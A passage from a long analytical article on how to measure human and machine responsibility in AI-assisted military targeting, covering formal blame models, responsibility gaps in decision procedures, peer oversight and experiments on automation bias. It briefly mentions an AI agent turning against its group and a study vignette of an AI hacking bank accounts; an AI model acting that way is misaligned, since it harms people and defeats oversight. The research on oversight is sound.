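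Basing blame on what investigators learn afterwards gives a third answer. The commander in the earlier example removed the analyst after the false-flag rate fell to 1%. She would have objected to striking 80% of the harmless vehicles that the classifier flagged. If an inquiry examines one of the eight wrong strikes per 1,000 vehicles and can't find out whether she would have objected, it will put the commander's degree of blame for removing her at 0.8. According to Chockler and Halpern, legal theories differ over whether blame should depend on the beliefs the person had, those the person should have had, or those available afterwards.

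### The cost of acting otherwise

A blame score of 0.8 seems harsh for a commander who removed the analyst to destroy 36 more launchers. The degree of blame does not account for such reasons. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) includes them by considering what the person would have had to give up by acting differently. In its example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom's survival depended entirely on Bob's choice, but people do not usually blame Bob.

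To find how blameworthy someone is for an outcome, they compare what he did with each alternative:

blameworthiness = (reduction in the probability of the outcome) × (N − extra cost) ÷ N

The reduction counts as 0 if the alternative would have made the outcome no less likely, and the extra cost counts as 0 if the alternative had a lower cost. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the extra cost lowers the score. The final score is the highest that any alternative produces.

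Suppose an officer strikes on the original classifier's flag alone, and the outcome being assessed is the death of people in a harmless vehicle. He could have held fire, or asked the analyst and followed her answer. The modeller measures the downside of each alternative as the expected number of launchers that would have escaped.

| Alternative | Reduction in the probability of a wrong strike | Extra cost | Score if N = 1 | Score if N = 10 |
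|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Ask the analyst | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

If N is 1, the officer's blameworthiness is 0.21, mainly because he didn't ask the analyst. If N is 10, it is 0.29, because he didn't hold fire. Changing N therefore changes what he is blamed for as well as how much. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that N depends on the situation and that its effect is somewhat subjective. Much like the ratio of wrong strikes to missed launchers, N expresses a value judgement, and anyone who sets it after the event will know who is harmed by the choice.

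The score measures the risk the officer took, so it would be the same if the vehicle had turned out to be a launcher. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this and treat causation as a separate part of moral responsibility. They cite research by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people judge how wrong an act was largely by the person's state of mind, but judge how much punishment the person deserves partly by what they caused.

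Intention is the third ingredient. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if he would have acted differently had his act not affected it. An officer who bombs a launcher beside an occupied house does not intend the family's deaths, because he would have bombed it even if they were certain to survive. An officer who bombs the house to terrify the town does intend them, because he would have had no reason to bomb it if nobody could die. The laws of war also distinguish attacking civilians from harming them incidentally, though they restrict both.

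This test also depends on the choice of variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. The person who diverts the trolley intends only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, but intends his death if the model has a single variable for it. A defence lawyer and a prosecutor could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence by using different models.

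### Blame within a team

People who contribute to a harm can get little or no blameworthiness if they expect others to cause it anyway. Suppose three officers decide by majority, and each is sure that the other two will approve an unjustified strike. Each believes that refusing would change nothing, so each scores 0, even if all of them wanted the victims dead. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe the same problem with 100 fishermen. If ten or more overfish, the lake will have no fish left, and each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish. Each therefore gets almost no blame for emptying the lake, even though they emptied it together.

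They solve this by first calculating a score for the group. They ask how much less likely the outcome would have been if the members had coordinated, then reduce the score according to how hard it would have been to coordinate. Fishermen with no common language get a low score. So might officers at three headquarters whose radio links are down, whereas officers in the same room would get a higher one.

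They then divide the group's score among its members with the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory. In the strike example, the three officers could join a group of refusers one at a time in any order. For each order, the credit goes to the officer whose arrival first makes the group able to stop the strike, and an officer's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders. The credit always goes to the first officer to join if all three must approve the strike, and to the second if two of three must approve. Each officer is first in a third of the orders and second in a third, so with free coordination and a group score of 1, each gets 1/3 under either rule.

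These are real shares, since they add up to the group's score. Unlike the degrees of 1 and 1/2, they don't show that any one officer could have stopped the strike alone under the unanimous rule. An inquiry might reasonably want both the shares and the degrees.

Shares can also differ between people who score the same on the earlier measure. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) considers a game with three players in which the third can determine the result with the help of either of the others. Suppose an operations officer could have stopped a strike with the support of either the lawyer or the intelligence officer, but nobody could have stopped it alone. All three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but the Shapley value gives the operations officer 2/3 and each of the others 1/6, because no group could have stopped the strike without him.

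### Decisions that follow one another

Friedenberg and Halpern allow each person one action, but in a headquarters an early report affects later choices. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies teams that act repeatedly towards a shared goal. It compares the result a team could expect from its actual policies, or rules for choosing actions, with the best result it could have expected, and divides the difference among the members as blame.

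They prove that the Shapley value is the only method that distributes exactly the full difference, treats equal contributors equally, and bases blame only on what each member contributes to each possible group. But they also show that it can assign someone more blame when they improve the result. In a small example, an intelligence cell can send a duty officer either detailed reports or simple warnings. Detailed reports are worth 10 if he reads them and 0 if he does not, and warnings are worth 2 whatever he does. He never reads the reports.

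| What the cell sends | Team's result | Shortfall from 10 | Cell's blame | Duty officer's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed reports | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Simple warnings | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The cell improves the result by switching to warnings, but its blame under the Shapley value quadruples because it gave up an arrangement that would have worked well with a different duty officer. An army that used these scores in staff appraisals would encourage the cell to keep sending reports that nobody read.

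Other methods have different defects. Blaming each member for the improvement he could have made alone never penalises a member for adopting a better policy, but the total blame can exceed the shortfall, or be very small when only joint action would have helped. The Banzhaf index, which averages a member's contribution over all groups with equal weight, can also assign too much blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that avoids both excessive blame and penalties for improvement, but it leaves some of the shortfall unexplained.

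They also consider what to do when investigators are unsure how people behaved. Their requirement of "Blackstone consistency" is that uncertainty must never increase anyone's blame. It is named after the jurist's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The requirement protects an operator whose logs were lost in an explosion, but also one who deleted them, so an army that adopted it would need a separate penalty for failing to keep records. In their simulations, the methods that assigned more total blame were typically less robust to uncertainty.

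### What an inquiry could use

The measures need different evidence.

| Measure | What investigators need | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy share | A log of machine outputs and final decisions over many cases | How far the human's decisions departed from what the machine's output predicted |
| Degree of responsibility | A causal model of one event, including the approval rule | How close one person was to being able to change the outcome |
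| Degree of blame | The same, with the probabilities the person believed or should have believed | How much responsibility the person could have expected |
| Blameworthiness | The probability of the outcome under each alternative, the costs, and N | How far a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk |
| Shapley share | What every possible group could have achieved | Each person's share of the group's score |

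The Shapley share quickly becomes impractical to compute as the number of people grows. One officer at each of the 24 stages between the decision to go to war and a strike would make almost 17 million possible groups. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) observes that the computation required generally limits formal measures to simple cases with few actions. It proposes a measure for moving robots and vehicles that needs less computation, based on how far one agent's movement reduces the safe movements open to another. Suppose a pedestrian would have had 20 safe ways to go if a robot had kept straight on, but has only five because it turned across her path. The robot removed 15 of the 20, so its score is 0.75.

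They compare against the movement that norms would lead people to expect of the robot, so someone has to decide what that movement is. Software that sends a duty officer a target two minutes before the target disappears also removes options, such as asking for a second drone. Calculating a score for this would require first deciding how much warning the officer was entitled to.

Most of these numbers would be of little help to a criminal court, which has to decide whether a particular person is guilty and cannot do that with a value such as 0.39. The entropy share is especially unsuitable because it averages over all the decisions a system makes, so the careful analyst gets the same score whether she studied a particular vehicle for ten minutes or never looked at it. Douer and Meyer hope their model will help with legal decisions as well as design, but it is much better suited to design.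 Before fielding a system, an army could calculate the operator's likely share and, if it was close to zero, either give her independent evidence or stop describing her as a safeguard.

The counterfactual models' scores are less useful to a court than the questions behind them, such as whether the officer could have stopped the strike alone, what he should have known, and what he would have had to give up to ask the analyst. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) proves that a group's actions caused an outcome, in Halpern and Pearl's sense, exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided everyone else behaved as the causal model describes.

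The argument would often be about that condition. Suppose an operator approved a wrong strike and claims that her superior would have overruled any refusal. If she is right, her refusal alone would not have prevented the strike. An inquiry could test her claim by looking at what happened after earlier refusals, but only if the army had recorded the strikes that someone stopped, or tried to stop, as carefully as the ones it carried out.

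## Decision procedures that leave nobody, or too many, responsible

When an army sets the order of decisions and the powers of each post, it also determines who can stop a strike. In *Responsible Mechanism Design*, Naumov (2026) proposes a new field of research that would design group procedures to make individuals accountable for their contributions. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) and *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) had already proved how restrictive that aim is.

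### Gaps and diffusion

Both papers define a person as responsible for a result if, at some point before it, she had a strategy that would have guaranteed a different result whatever everyone else did. The idea comes from the principle, discussed by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in 1969, that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Unlike the degree of responsibility, this test gives only a yes or a no, and someone who could have prevented the result only with other people's help does not count as responsible.

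A procedure has a responsibility gap if it can produce a result for which nobody is responsible in this sense. It allows diffusion of responsibility if it can produce a result for which two or more people are responsible.

Naumov and Tao illustrate diffusion with US lawmaking. Congress, which they treat as a single agent, can reject a bill or send it to the president. The president can sign or veto it, and Congress can then override a veto or let the bill die.

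| What happens | Is Congress responsible? | Is the president responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Congress rejects the bill | Yes | No |
| The president signs it | Yes | No |
| The president vetoes it and Congress overrides him | Yes | No |
| The president vetoes it and Congress lets it die | Yes | Yes |

In the last case, the president could have made the bill law by signing it, and Congress could have done so by overriding his veto, so each can blame the other. The president is not responsible for a law he signs, because Congress could have passed it over his veto.

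### Elected dictatorships

In these papers, a dictator is anyone who can guarantee whichever result she likes, whatever the others do. Congress is one, since it can always kill a bill and can always pass one. An elected dictatorship is a procedure in which somebody becomes a dictator at some point, whichever way events go. "Elected" means only that the earlier moves select her. Naumov and Tao prove three theorems for procedures in which everyone knows all the earlier moves:

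- a procedure for deciding between yes and no has no gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship;
- if the members act one at a time, any procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship, however many alternatives there are;
- if there are only two members, any such procedure without diffusion is a plain dictatorship, in which one of them can guarantee any result from the start.

One half of the first theorem holds because a dictator could have guaranteed the opposite of whatever happened, so she is responsible for it. For the other half, suppose there is a path on which nobody becomes a dictator, and that at the earliest point where anyone can guarantee an answer, Ann can guarantee yes. Ann cannot also guarantee no, because that would make her a dictator, and nobody else can guarantee no while she can guarantee yes. From there, the decision can proceed so that she keeps her power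 to guarantee yes and nobody ever gains the power to guarantee no. The answer is then yes, and nobody could have prevented it. If nobody can guarantee either answer at any point on the path, the path itself leaves a gap.

The second theorem is much harder to prove, but the main idea is that anyone who passes a decision on must have no power over the result. Suppose Ann can either order her unit to hold fire or pass the decision to Bob, who can strike or hold fire. If Bob strikes, both could have prevented it. To avoid this, Ann's only choice must be who decides next. The people she chooses between must also have the same alternatives, because if Bob could strike and Carol could not, Ann could have prevented Bob's strike by choosing Carol. Once a designer has removed all such cases, the last person has every alternative and everyone before her can only help to select her.

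When there are two members, they are playing a game that one of them must win by becoming the dictator first. In a finite game of this kind, where players take turns and see every move, one player always has a winning strategy. That member can therefore guarantee any result from the beginning.

A group of three can avoid both problems without a dictator at the start. In Naumov and Tao's hypothetical example, a colonial assembly sends a bill to either the king or the governor. The king makes a final decision, while the governor can pass the bill to the king or return it to the assembly for a final vote. Nobody knows at the start who will decide, but one party always ends up making the final decision alone.

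The converse of the second theorem is false, since the American procedure is an elected dictatorship and still allows diffusion. But together the theorems imply that a procedure has both faults if members take turns making a yes-or-no decision and never leave the whole decision to one member. Nobody is responsible for some outcomes, and at least two people are responsible for others.

### When people do not know enough

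These theorems assume that people know what has happened so far. Suppose Alice hides a long straw and a short one in her hand, and Bob draws the short one. He could have drawn the long one, but it seems wrong to hold him responsible when he could not tell which was which. Naumov and Tao therefore require that, when information is imperfect, a person is responsible only if she also knew how to bring about the other result.

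Gap-free procedures and elected dictatorships then no longer match exactly. A procedure has no gap if, on every path, somebody at some point knows how to guarantee either answer. Some procedures without such a person also avoid gaps, but only if, on every path, somebody knows how to guarantee one answer and has some way of guaranteeing the other, perhaps without knowing what it is. Meeting this weaker condition does not always prevent a gap.

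### A machine nominates and an officer approves

The following example applies Naumov and Tao's definitions to targeting, which they do not analyse themselves. A machine watches a road and decides whether to nominate each vehicle as a target. An officer approves or rejects each nomination and cannot order a strike without one. In this example, approval always leads to a strike.

| What happens | Could the machine have guaranteed the opposite? | Could the officer have guaranteed the opposite? | Who is responsible? |
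|---|---|---|---|
| Nominated and approved: strike | Yes, by not nominating | Yes, by rejecting | Both |
| Nominated and rejected: no strike | No | Yes, by approving | The officer |
| Never nominated: no strike | No, because she might have rejected the nomination | No, because she had nothing to approve | Nobody |

Responsibility is diffused if the first vehicle was a harmless lorry, and there is a responsibility gap if the last was a launcher that later fired rockets at a town. The original classifier in the launcher case misses 20 launchers in every 1,000 vehicles, and under this procedure nobody is responsible for any of those misses. An inquiry might not even find a record of them, since no person made a decision about those vehicles.

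The army could close this gap by letting the officer order a strike on any vehicle in the drone video. This would make her a dictator, responsible for every result. But the classifier leaves 740 vehicles unflagged, and the 20 launchers among them may look to her just like the 720 harmless ones. In that case, like Bob with the straws, she would be able to choose correctly but would not know how.

Whether the officer is responsible also depends on how the inquiry describes the harm. If the harm is a wrong strike, she always knows how to prevent it, by rejecting every nomination. If missed launchers also count as harm, she may not know any strategy that prevents it. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) uses the broader kind of description for a case in which factories must dump waste in one of several lakes. A factory could save the fish in one lake by endangering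 those in another, so a strategy counts as preventing harm only if it protects every lake. If an inquiry took that approach and required the officer to know the strategy, she would not be responsible for striking a wrongly flagged lorry unless she had been able to tell it from a launcher.

### Responsibility for the gap itself

Someone may still be responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, gives the example of Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced to 100 years in prison for murder. The governor could release him only if a state board recommended it. If the board refused, neither the board nor the governor could have guaranteed his release, just as neither the machine nor the officer could have guaranteed a strike on the launcher that the machine never nominated.

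In 2014, legislators introduced a bill that would let the governor act alone. If the legislature had rejected it and the board had refused to recommend release, nobody would have been responsible for keeping Beach in prison. But the legislature would have been responsible for that gap, because it could have closed it by passing the bill. Montana's House of Representatives did in fact approve the bill, and the governor granted Beach clemency in 2015.

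A headquarters that forbids strikes without a machine's nomination is in the legislature's position. If a launcher is missed and nobody is responsible, the headquarters is responsible for that gap, because it could have let the officer act alone. The machine is also responsible for the gap, because nominating the launcher would have let the officer decide. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, prove that somebody is always responsible at some level if each member acts once and in turn. But an inquiry that considered only the machine and the officer would find the machine responsible for the gap. To find a person who can explain it, the inquiry has to include whoever wrote the rule.

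### Unity of command and two-person rules

Unity of command is the military principle that one commander should have the authority to direct all forces with a common purpose. It resembles a plain dictatorship. Naumov and Tao describe a university dean who can decide a question herself or give it to a committee of three, which votes by paper ballot. No committee member can guarantee a result, so the dean alone is responsible for whatever the committee decides. A brigade commander who passed strike requests to a board of three officers would likewise be solely responsible for the board's decisions, which fits the maxim that a commander cannot delegate responsibility.

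If a commander lets an artillery officer decide whether to fire, and he shells a village, both of them could have prevented it. Unity of command therefore allows diffusion of responsibility, and armies generally accept this, since the officer's guilt does not excuse the commander who gave him authority to fire. Real commanders also have less power than a dictator in the theorems. They can usually stop a strike but cannot guarantee one, because an aircrew may refuse an unlawful order or a superior may intervene. So when a strike does not take place, there may be nobody who could have guaranteed it, even under unity of command.

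Two-person rules deliberately divide control. Naumov and Tao analyse the rule for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The president authorises a launch, and two officers then turn their keys at the same time. The keys are 12 feet apart so that one person cannot turn both. If the missiles are launched, the president and both officers are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If an enemy attacks with nuclear weapons and the missiles are not launched, nobody is responsible, because the president could not guarantee that the officers would turn their keys, and neither officer could guarantee that the other would.

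If the officers turned their keys one after the other, the gap would be smaller. The second officer, having seen the first key turn, could guarantee the launch and would be responsible for refusing. Jiang and Naumov point out that traffic rules similarly use order, by making one driver give way to another. But turning the missile keys in sequence might give a single officer time to turn both. An unauthorised nuclear launch would be terrible enough to justify accepting both diffusion and a gap to prevent it.

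An army could defend nominate-and-approve in the same way if it feared wrong strikes much more than missed launchers. But the comparison with the missile crew fails if the officer simply approves every nomination.

### Testing the assumptions

Defining responsibility as the power to prevent harm is too narrow in some cases. Suppose three people vote by paper ballot on whether to spare a cat, and all three vote to kill it. None could have saved the cat alone, so none is responsible under this definition. Mohsen and Naumov, who give this example, say that most people would hold all three responsible. Under an alternative definition, people are responsible if they did not make their best effort to prevent the harm, so all three voters would be responsible. But this definition has no clear meaning when people act in turn, because the best action may depend on what others do later.

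Naumov and Tao cite the paper ballot as a way to avoid diffusion without a dictator. With three or more voters, it avoids diffusion only because it never makes anyone responsible. If an army used such a ballot to decide on strikes, nobody would be responsible for any of them.

The definition can also be too broad. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of a man who brakes at a yellow light and is hit from behind by a lorry. He could have avoided the collision by driving on, and the lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so by the definition he alone is responsible. The driver of a harmless vehicle who died in a mistaken strike would also be responsible, if the model included him, because he could have stayed at home. The definition identifies who could have prevented an outcome, but deciding who had a duty to prevent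 it requires a separate judgement.

A test based only on guarantees also leaves out probability. The independent analyst in the launcher case can lower the share of wrong strikes from 31% to 10%, but she cannot guarantee that a strike will hit a launcher. An officer who did not bother to ask her has clearly done something wrong, yet the test may miss it.

The first theorem holds only when there are two options, as Naumov and Tao acknowledge. Suppose a headquarters can strike, wait for a second drone or withdraw. A lawyer rules out one option, and the commander chooses between the other two. Neither is ever a dictator, because a dictator must be able to guarantee any of the three. The lawyer cannot guarantee any option, and the commander can guarantee only the two the lawyer leaves her. There is still no gap, since each of them could have prevented whatever happened. The diffusion theorem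 still holds, and the lawyer and the commander share responsibility for every result. None of these models covers an option that nobody put on the list, such as calling the driver's mobile phone.

Finally, the proofs treat a machine that makes a choice like any other agent, but the law does not. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that an AI agent cannot be legally responsible because it lacks legal personhood, intent or capacity. If only people count, the officer alone is responsible for a wrong strike, and still nobody is responsible for the missed launcher. The table no longer shows diffusion, but the officer has no more information or time than before, and she may simply have become a moral crumple zone.

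Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, a machine's responsibility should probably pass to its owners and manufacturers. The engineer who chose the classifier's cut-off would then share responsibility for the wrong strike. She would not be responsible for the missed launcher, because even if a lower cut-off had led the machine to nominate it, the officer might have rejected it. Passing responsibility on can also involve many people. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous AI agents may become too diffuse to have any force.

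### Several people who each answer in full

Diffusion is a fault only if sharing responsibility weakens it. The definition does not divide responsibility into portions. When both officers turn their keys, each could have prevented the launch alone, even though the other could have too. An army could therefore reject "he could have stopped it too" as an excuse, just as a court can convict two people of the same murder without reducing either's guilt.

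Jiang and Naumov reply that more people to blame does not mean more accountability, because in practice each person may leave the others to act and then blame them. This is a claim about behaviour, so it has to be settled by experiments rather than theorems. Accountability may also depend on the procedure. Two officers who must each write down their own reasons before seeing the other's have less opportunity to shift responsibility to each other than two who sign the same form.

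Mohsen and Naumov make shared responsibility a design goal. Under what they call peer k-oversight, at least k agents are responsible for every harmful result. With k equal to 2, one agent that makes a mistake or turns against the group cannot cause the harm if another uses its power to prevent it. In their example, there are three lakes, and each of six factories must dump a load of waste in one of the two lakes near it. Four loads in one lake kill the fish. Two AI agents control three factories each. Either agent can prevent the harm by spreading its own loads evenly over the three lakes, because no lake can then receive more than three loads in total, so both are responsible if fish die.

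They prove that if some division of control achieves k-oversight, a division among just k agents can achieve it too. An army that wants two people responsible for every wrong strike therefore never needs more than two people with the right powers, and requiring more approvals may add nothing. Designers can find such a division efficiently if they have every step of the procedure written out. Jiang and Naumov show that if designers have only a compact set of rules, there is no efficient general method even for checking the procedure for gaps or diffusion, under standard assumptions in computer science.

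The designers still have to choose which harm to guard against. Giving two people a veto protects civilians from a wrong strike. To make two people responsible for a missed launcher, each would need the power to insist on a strike, and then neither could veto one. Mohsen and Naumov suggest that future work could require more oversight for more serious harms, much as strikes above a casualty cut-off go to a higher commander.

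Nominate-and-approve already provides 2-oversight of wrong strikes if the machine counts as an agent. But of the two, only the officer can account for her decision to an inquiry. If the second agent is meant to ensure that two people are each fully answerable, the army needs another person with a veto and her own evidence about the target.

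## How operators behave and how others blame them

An officer with a veto and her own evidence is a safeguard only if she uses them when the machine is wrong. In most of the formal models she does, because she is assumed to have consistent values and correct beliefs about the machine's error rates. Psychologists have tested such assumptions by asking people to make a judgement, showing them a machine's answer, and recording what they do next.

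People can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without weighing other evidence. It may lead an officer to strike a lorry because software labelled it a launcher, or to ignore a launcher because no alert sounded. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. As an example, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this.

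### Trusting a good machine too little

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested their own model of the human share in a decision. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University acted as factory inspectors. On each trial they saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a group of longer, defective items or a group of shorter, intact ones. The groups overlapped, so the students could never be certain from length alone. A red or green light showed the result from a classification system.

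Each student worked with a weak system that was right 69% of the time and a strong one that was right 87% of the time. For half the students, the two groups of items overlapped so much that students could tell them apart by eye only about as well as the weak system could. The other students saw groups that were easier to distinguish, and their unaided accuracy matched the strong system's. Students gained or lost points on every trial and saw at once whether they had been right. They had 50 practice trials with each system before the 50 that counted.

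The table compares the share the model predicts for a perfectly rational person with the share Douer and Meyer measured from the students' choices.

| Student's own ability | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The model did well except when weak students used the strong system. These students should have followed the light almost every time, but they overestimated their own ability. By adding their own judgment, they told good items from bad ones less accurately than the system did alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles. An auditor who saw a human share of 46% in a targeting log might mistake it for healthy independence.

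In a second experiment, 30 students with weak ability used two strong systems. One was tuned to match the students' priorities, while the other was tuned so heavily toward catching defects that it also flagged 65% of the intact items. The model predicts that the human share of responsibility rises from 12% with the first system to 73% with the second. Across the two experiments, its predictions correlated strongly with what students did and with how responsible they felt.

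In the first experiment, weak students rated their contribution on a scale from 1 to 7, averaging 2.5 with the strong system and 4.3 with the weak one. Their opinion of the system influenced these ratings more than their actual contribution did. An officer who hears that a targeting system is excellent might therefore feel less responsible for its strikes, however much she contributes to them.

Students also rated whether another person using the system "remains responsible" for the work. With the strong system, weak students rated this 4.3, well above the 2.5 they gave their own contribution. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judge themselves and others alike, but they rescaled both sets of answers before comparing them, which removes any difference in level. The questions also had different wording, and the students may have thought that a person can contribute little and still be responsible.

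### Giving up a correct judgement

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite mistake. Participants played drone operators after being reminded that errors could kill children. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with either an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

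| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a university laboratory | 423, online |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy of final answers when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The reversal rates include wrong first answers, which participants were more willing to change. If first answers in the first experiment were equally accurate in trials with and without disagreement, the fall from 72.1% to 53.8% implies that participants gave up slightly more than half of their correct judgements.

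Changing one's mind could be rational, since someone who is right 72% of the time should accept a correction from an adviser who is right 80% of the time. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Their mistake was to believe the robot was competent without evidence, although it had told them that it could be wrong. They never learned which answers were correct, so they could not discover that its advice was worthless.

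The students in Tel Aviv saw their results after every trial and trusted a good system too little. Feedback may explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differed. The students could still see the rectangle when they decided, while the drone operators had to remember something they had seen only briefly. Real operators may be in either position. An analyst with a live video feed can look again, but an officer who receives only a name and a score cannot.

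In the first experiment, participants who changed their answers after the robot disagreed had started out less confident (49 out of 100) than those who kept theirs (66), and they were no more confident afterwards. If officers behave in the same way, some will approve a strike while believing the identification is little more likely to be right than wrong, and a record of only the approval will not show their doubt.

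Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not resemble real target identification and that future research should use people with military expertise. Their percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a trained operator would give way.

### Experiments with cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Respondents had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People who knew a little about AI were more prone to automation bias than those who knew a lot.

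In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier trials with AI advice, the survey group switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. These rates include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the predicted rates were 18.2% for the survey group and 8.3% for the cadets.

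This is good evidence that the cadets behaved differently, but weaker evidence about why. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also all at one selective American academy, received a small course credit for taking part, and answered three years after the public did. Respondents' knowledge and experience of AI did not predict errors once the analysis accounted for which group they belonged to, which makes it less likely that lessons about AI are the main explanation.

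Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials among both cadets and the public, and infer that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice. The 45% figure is doubtful. They say they analyzed only trials in which the AI contradicted the respondent, but the 1,592 trials for the public are almost exactly the number expected if they had included every easier trial with AI advice. Some people counted as rejecting correct advice had probably just kept an answer that was already correct.

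Moral judgements can shift in the same way as identifications. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser in a command simulation for three months. Each cadet then chose among five options in an imaginary war, ranging from saving all the civilians, with 6 million deaths in total, to saving all the soldiers, with 4 million. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human.

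The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice, 28 changed it again, and 16 ended with their original choice. Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their choice because someone asked them again. The groups were also so small that the study could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between robot and human advisers. Even so, the result poses a problem for methods that ask a commander to state the value of a civilian life. If her answer depends on which adviser spoke last, the weight in the software may reflect that more than her settled view.

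There is less evidence about serving officers. Kahn and colleagues cite surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which military respondents trusted AI in theory but took a conservative view of how armies should use and oversee it. The serving medics in DARPA's programme also rated their trust in different systems. Neither the surveys nor the medics' ratings measure how often officers catch a machine's mistakes.

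Caution about delegating does not necessarily protect people from bad advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people to choose among AI advisers for everyday dilemmas. Participants refused every adviser available in 38% of choices when the adviser would act on their behalf, compared with 12% when they would only consult it. A person who keeps the decision out of caution can still do whatever the adviser recommends, as many of the imaginary drone operators did.

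### How people divide the blame

If an officer approves a machine's nomination and the strike kills civilians, the public may blame the officer or the machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,801 online participants, about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a colleague. An audit found that the team had made an error, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but nothing showed which member had caused it. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 put all of it on the employee. Some imagined being that employee, and others judged as observers.

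| Experiment | Who judged | Employee's share with AI | Employee's share with a colleague | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | The employee | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | An observer | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | An observer | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | The employee | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 (601 people) | An observer | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
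| 4 | The employee | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size is the difference measured in standard deviations; 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. The difference is in the same direction in every comparison. People who imagined working with a colleague assigned themselves less than half the responsibility, which fits Jiang and Naumov's expectation that those who share a decision will blame each other. They found it harder to pass responsibility to software.

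Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. People see an AI system as working within limits set by others, so they treat the human as the one who could have questioned or overridden the result. In the second experiment, differences in perceived autonomy accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified the blame. The researchers did not publicly register their plans for the experiments beforehand.

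Other experiments seem to show that AI draws blame away from people. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), about 160 participants read one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts after dealing with a user. They rated the blame of the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
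|---|---|---|
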